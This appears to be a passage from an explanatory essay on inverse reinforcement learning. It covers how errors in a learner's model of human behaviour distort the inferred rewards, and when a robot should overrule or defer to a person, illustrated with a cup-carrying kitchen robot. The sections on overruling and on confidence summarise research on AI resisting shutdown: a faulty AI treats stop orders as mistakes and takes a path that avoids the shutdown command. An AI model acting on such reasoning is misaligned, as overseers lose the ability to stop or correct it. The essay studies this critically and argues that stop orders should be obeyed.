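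Log-concavity can fail in very simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move if an unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They therefore tested whether the error stays small in practice. They simulated demonstrators who discounted the future too steeply, misjudged how their moves would turn out, or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from their play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then gave the learner human models ranging from near-perfect piloting to an exact copy of the network. As the model came closer to the players, the error in the inferred position shrank, and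 the researchers saw no sign that a small flaw in the model caused a large error.

This is good news about A, the claim that the human model is accurate enough, but the objective was a single number and one network represented all ten people. The bound also assumes F, that the true objective is in the learner's space, so it offers no protection in the case of the cup.

### Which errors a learner can tolerate

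Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error by the distance between two sets of numbers. A weight of 0.01 on height and a weight of −0.01 are very close, but one robot would carry cups high and the other low. They prefer to ask whether the inferred reward function ranks ways of behaving as the true one does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the human model leave that ranking intact, given unlimited data:

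| What the learner assumes | What is actually true | What the learner is sure to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model with some β | Boltzmann model with another β | The ranking of all ways of behaving |
| Boltzmann model | The person takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | The best way of behaving |
| Any of the usual models, with the wrong discount factor | The same model, with the right one | Neither |
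| Any of the usual models, with a wrong picture of what actions lead to | The same model, with the right picture | Neither |
| Perfect rationality | Anything else | Neither |

Their 2024 analysis showed that an error in the discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. They had previously presumed that a small error would do only slight harm.

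The cause is potential-based shaping, which changes rewards without changing behaviour only if it uses the right discount factor. Suppose the woman still earns 10 for putting a cup on the table and her discount factor is 0.91, but the robot assumes 0.9. It sees her go straight to the table. Her behaviour fits a reward function that gives −900 for moving a cup to the counter, 100 for each step it stays there and 1,010 for moving it on to the table. At 0.9, going straight to the table is worth 10, stopping at the counter 9, and leaving the cup there for good 0. At 0.91, leaving it on the counter is worth about 111. If the designers later correct the discount factor without relearning the rewards, the robot will put cups on the counter and leave them there.

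Hong and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a small error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the rewards. The results are consistent because those assumptions exclude shaping. Shaping doesn't change the probability of any action, so the curve is flat in that direction, c is 0 and the bound is infinite. Shaping is possible when a learner can assign any reward to any action, but not when it has only one unknown number to learn.

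People with a systematic bias may not take the best action most often, so even the generous second row of the table does not cover them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated many such biases and found that a learner that assumed Boltzmann behaviour could do worse than one that ignored the person and kept its prior beliefs. In one case, a walker on a small grid looks at most four steps ahead and heads for a reward near the bottom rather than another near the top. The learner concludes that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, because a Boltzmann chooser would head for the bottom only if that were true. But the walker never considered the top reward, so the walk is no evidence about its size.

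The learner could often avoid this if it knew the type of bias, even if it misjudged the degree. A correctly modelled bias could even make people's preferences easier to infer. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged in the same way whether or not they cared about speed, while short-sighted drivers tried to overtake only if they cared about it a lot. All of these people were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers have no independent way to know what real people want.

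### Overruling the person

A robot that knows people make mistakes can correct those mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches to manual driving by accident.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" models a person who gives a robot a series of orders that are usually, but not always, the best ones. The robot infers her objective from the orders so far and does what is best under that objective, even if she has just ordered something else. The paper proves that if the robot's assumptions are right, this robot does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and does better unless obeying was always the best policy. Suppose the person wants ten cups carried low but says "high" for one of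 them by mistake. An obedient robot carries that cup high, while a robot that has worked out what she wants carries all ten low.

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot wrong assumptions. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, a robot that lacked some features disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the right list, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore advise giving robots too many features rather than too few, although a larger objective space also makes a misfit harder to notice.

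The effect of misjudging β depends on how the robot chooses an objective. If it uses the one that best fits the orders, a wrong β only rescales the estimated weights, without changing what the robot does. If it averages over all objectives according to their probability, which is the best method when its assumptions are right, a wrong β matters because β determines how quickly the orders outweigh the prior.

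Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it received. A robot that acts on the best-fitting objective would obey a single order whenever at least one objective it can consider makes that order the best choice. If too many orders fail the check, the robot is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

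The woman's push would fail the test if the robot's weights could not be negative, because no mix of efficient movement and distance from the laptop makes pushing down the better option. The push would pass if negative weights were allowed, since the robot could then infer that she wants the cup close to the laptop.

### How confidence removes the reason to defer

The case against overruling people starts from the same theory. Suppose an action is worth either 1 or −1 to the woman, and the robot gives a probability p, above one half, that it is worth 1. Acting at once is worth 2p − 1 on average. If the robot lets her decide and she decides wrongly with probability e, the average is p − e. The robot should therefore defer to her only when e is smaller than 1 − p, its own chance of being wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise describes how a robot has less incentive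 to let itself be switched off when it is too certain of what a person wants and thinks that person irrational.

This rule is sensible if p is right. But after one push, the kitchen robot with β fixed at 3 was 95 per cent sure that the woman wanted economical movement, which she did not. By this rule, it should overrule her on that question if she is wrong more than one time in twenty.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when the stakes are higher. An AI can carry on with a task or shut down, and shutting down is worth 0. Carrying on is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and only the operator knows which case it is. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the AI mistake the −50 for 54. The AI assumes that the operator gives the best order at least 99 per cent of the time.

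A faulty AI expects to gain from carrying on in either case. An order to shut down is therefore improbable under every objective it considers, just as the push was, so it can only treat the order as a mistake. In 5 per cent of games the AI is faulty and carrying on is disastrous, and these games reduce the operator's average payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives. If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to shut down on command, the operator can gain 0.9 on average.

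Hard-coding shutdown works only if the AI can't avoid it. When Carey adds a path that avoids the places where the shutdown command works, the faulty AI takes it. Rewarding the AI generously for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. If the reward exactly matches what the AI would otherwise have expected, small differences decide the outcome, such as whether avoiding the command slightly lowers or raises its reward.

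Milli and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the faulty AI, because the theorem assumes that the AI's beliefs follow correctly from a correct starting point. Their test for missing features may not help either. Suppose the software gives two actions the same label. It will predict the operator's orders perfectly, pass the test, and may then always perform the worse action. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separately verified module, not on the AI's whole model of the world being right.

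Other work also finds that deference depends on strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a value learner of this kind will follow shutdown requests under four conditions. Two of these are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows what she has observed. *The Off-Switch Game*, the 2017 paper that started this line of research, left out private information. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), later researchers added it and found that even an AI with the right goals may then resist being switched off.

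A robot gains from overruling people by correcting many small mistakes, which requires good models. The losses are largest when its models are wrong, which is also when it is least able to tell. That seems a good reason to let a robot second-guess how high a person wants a cup held, but not an order to stop, at least where stopping is safe.

### Four responses to the push

After the push, the robot could change its weights, ignore the push, comply without generalising, or ask. Changing the weights is the standard response and the worst of the four here. Neither of the robot's objectives rewards a low cup, so changing their weights leaves the cup high, just as ignoring the push would. It also makes the robot confident of something false, which it will carry into other tasks.

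Complying without generalising means lowering this cup, leaving the weights alone and recording the push as unexplained. To compare it with ignoring and asking, take the 0.59 chance from the Bayesian calculation that the woman has a real concern the robot lacks. Suppose ignoring the push costs 10 if the concern is real, complying costs 2 if it is not, and asking costs 0.5 either way because it interrupts her. The expected costs are:

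- Ignore: 0.59 × 10 = 5.9
- Comply: 0.41 × 2 = 0.82
- Ask: 0.5

Asking is the best option here, slightly ahead of complying. In general, if p is the chance of a real concern, the expected loss is 10p from ignoring the push and 2 × (1 − p) from complying. Asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between 5 and 75 per cent. The robot should ignore the push when p is below that range and comply when p is above it.

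The 0.59 depended on the unmeasured likelihood of the push under an unlisted wish. Varying that likelihood changed which assumption took the blame, but it has much less effect on what the robot should do:

| Likelihood of the push under an unlisted wish | Chance of a real concern | Ignore | Comply | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
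| 1 | 0.77 | 7.7 | 0.46 | 0.5 |

Asking is cheapest in the first three rows and nearly so in the last.

The best response depends more on the possible losses than on the likelihood. At a probability of 0.59, the robot should comply if the loss from asking exceeds 0.82, as it would if the cup were about to hit something and there were no time to talk. It should also comply if her answers mislead it 10 per cent of the time, because the expected loss from asking is then 0.5 + 0.1 × (5.9 + 0.82), or about 1.17. But if lowering the cup by mistake could scald a child, so that the loss from complying wrongly were 50 instead of 2, the expected loss from complying would be 20.5, compared with 5.9 from ignoring the push, and a robot that could not ask should ignore it.

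The comparison also covers only one cup. If the robot complies without generalising, she has to push every cup down, whereas answering one question could spare her all the later pushes. But a robot that asks about every accidental bump soon becomes a nuisance, which is a reason to save questions for pushes that are surprising under all of its objectives. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyses a robot that allows for human mistakes in a similar way. It asks for confirmation, perhaps several times, and commits to obeying if the person confirms every time. Repeated confirmation protects against slips, but not against a mistake that the person makes consistently.

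The robot cannot work out the loss of 10 by itself, because ignoring the push carries no loss under both of its objectives. Its designers have to tell it that a concern it can't represent may matter a great deal.

### Doing acceptably under every remaining objective

A robot can also choose without using the 0.59. Lazzati and Metelli propose that a learner consider every reward function compatible with the feedback, find the largest loss each choice could cause under any of them, and make the choice with the smallest such loss. In their example, the learner estimates how much more Alice would like one way of driving along a road than another. Six pieces of feedback leave the answer anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. The learner estimates 0.2, the midpoint, which is wrong by at most 0.82. The true value was 0.39. Most existing methods would pick an arbitrary compatible reward function, so their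 estimate could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

Here is the same rule in the kitchen, with invented costs for three things the robot could do if it can't ask:

| | She wants economical movement | She wants distance from the laptop | She wants a low cup | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup high | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Lower it where she pushed | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Swing it clear of the laptop, then lower it | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

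The rule selects the last option. A robot certain that she wanted efficient movement would have kept the cup high, and one certain that she wanted the cup low would have lowered it where she pushed.

However, the guarantee holds only if the true reward function is among those the learner considers. Without the low-cup column, keeping the cup high has a worst case of 0, and the robot would ignore the push. The rule also depends on what counts as "compatible" with the push. If the robot takes the push as proof that pushing was at least as good as leaving the arm alone, neither of its original objectives is compatible, and the rule has no objectives to compare. If it allows that her choice may have been up to 3 units worse than the best one, both objectives remain compatible and the push has no effect.

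Designers could add a stand-in for wishes they have not thought of, such as "she wants the arm to move the way she pushed it". But they can't include every reward function, because every option would then have a terrible worst case, as in Everitt and colleagues' proof about corrupted rewards.

Worst-case reasoning also gives a far-fetched concern as much weight as a likely one. If the chance of a real concern were only 1 per cent, ignoring the push would cost 0.1 on average and asking would cost 0.5, but a robot using the worst-case rule would still ask after every bump. A compromise is to apply the rule only to probabilities that the designers can't narrow down. If they know only that the chance of a real concern lies between 0.10 and 0.77, the highest expected cost is 7.7 for ignoring, 1.8 for complying and 0.5 for asking. The robot should then ask, or lower the cup if the woman has already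 left the room.
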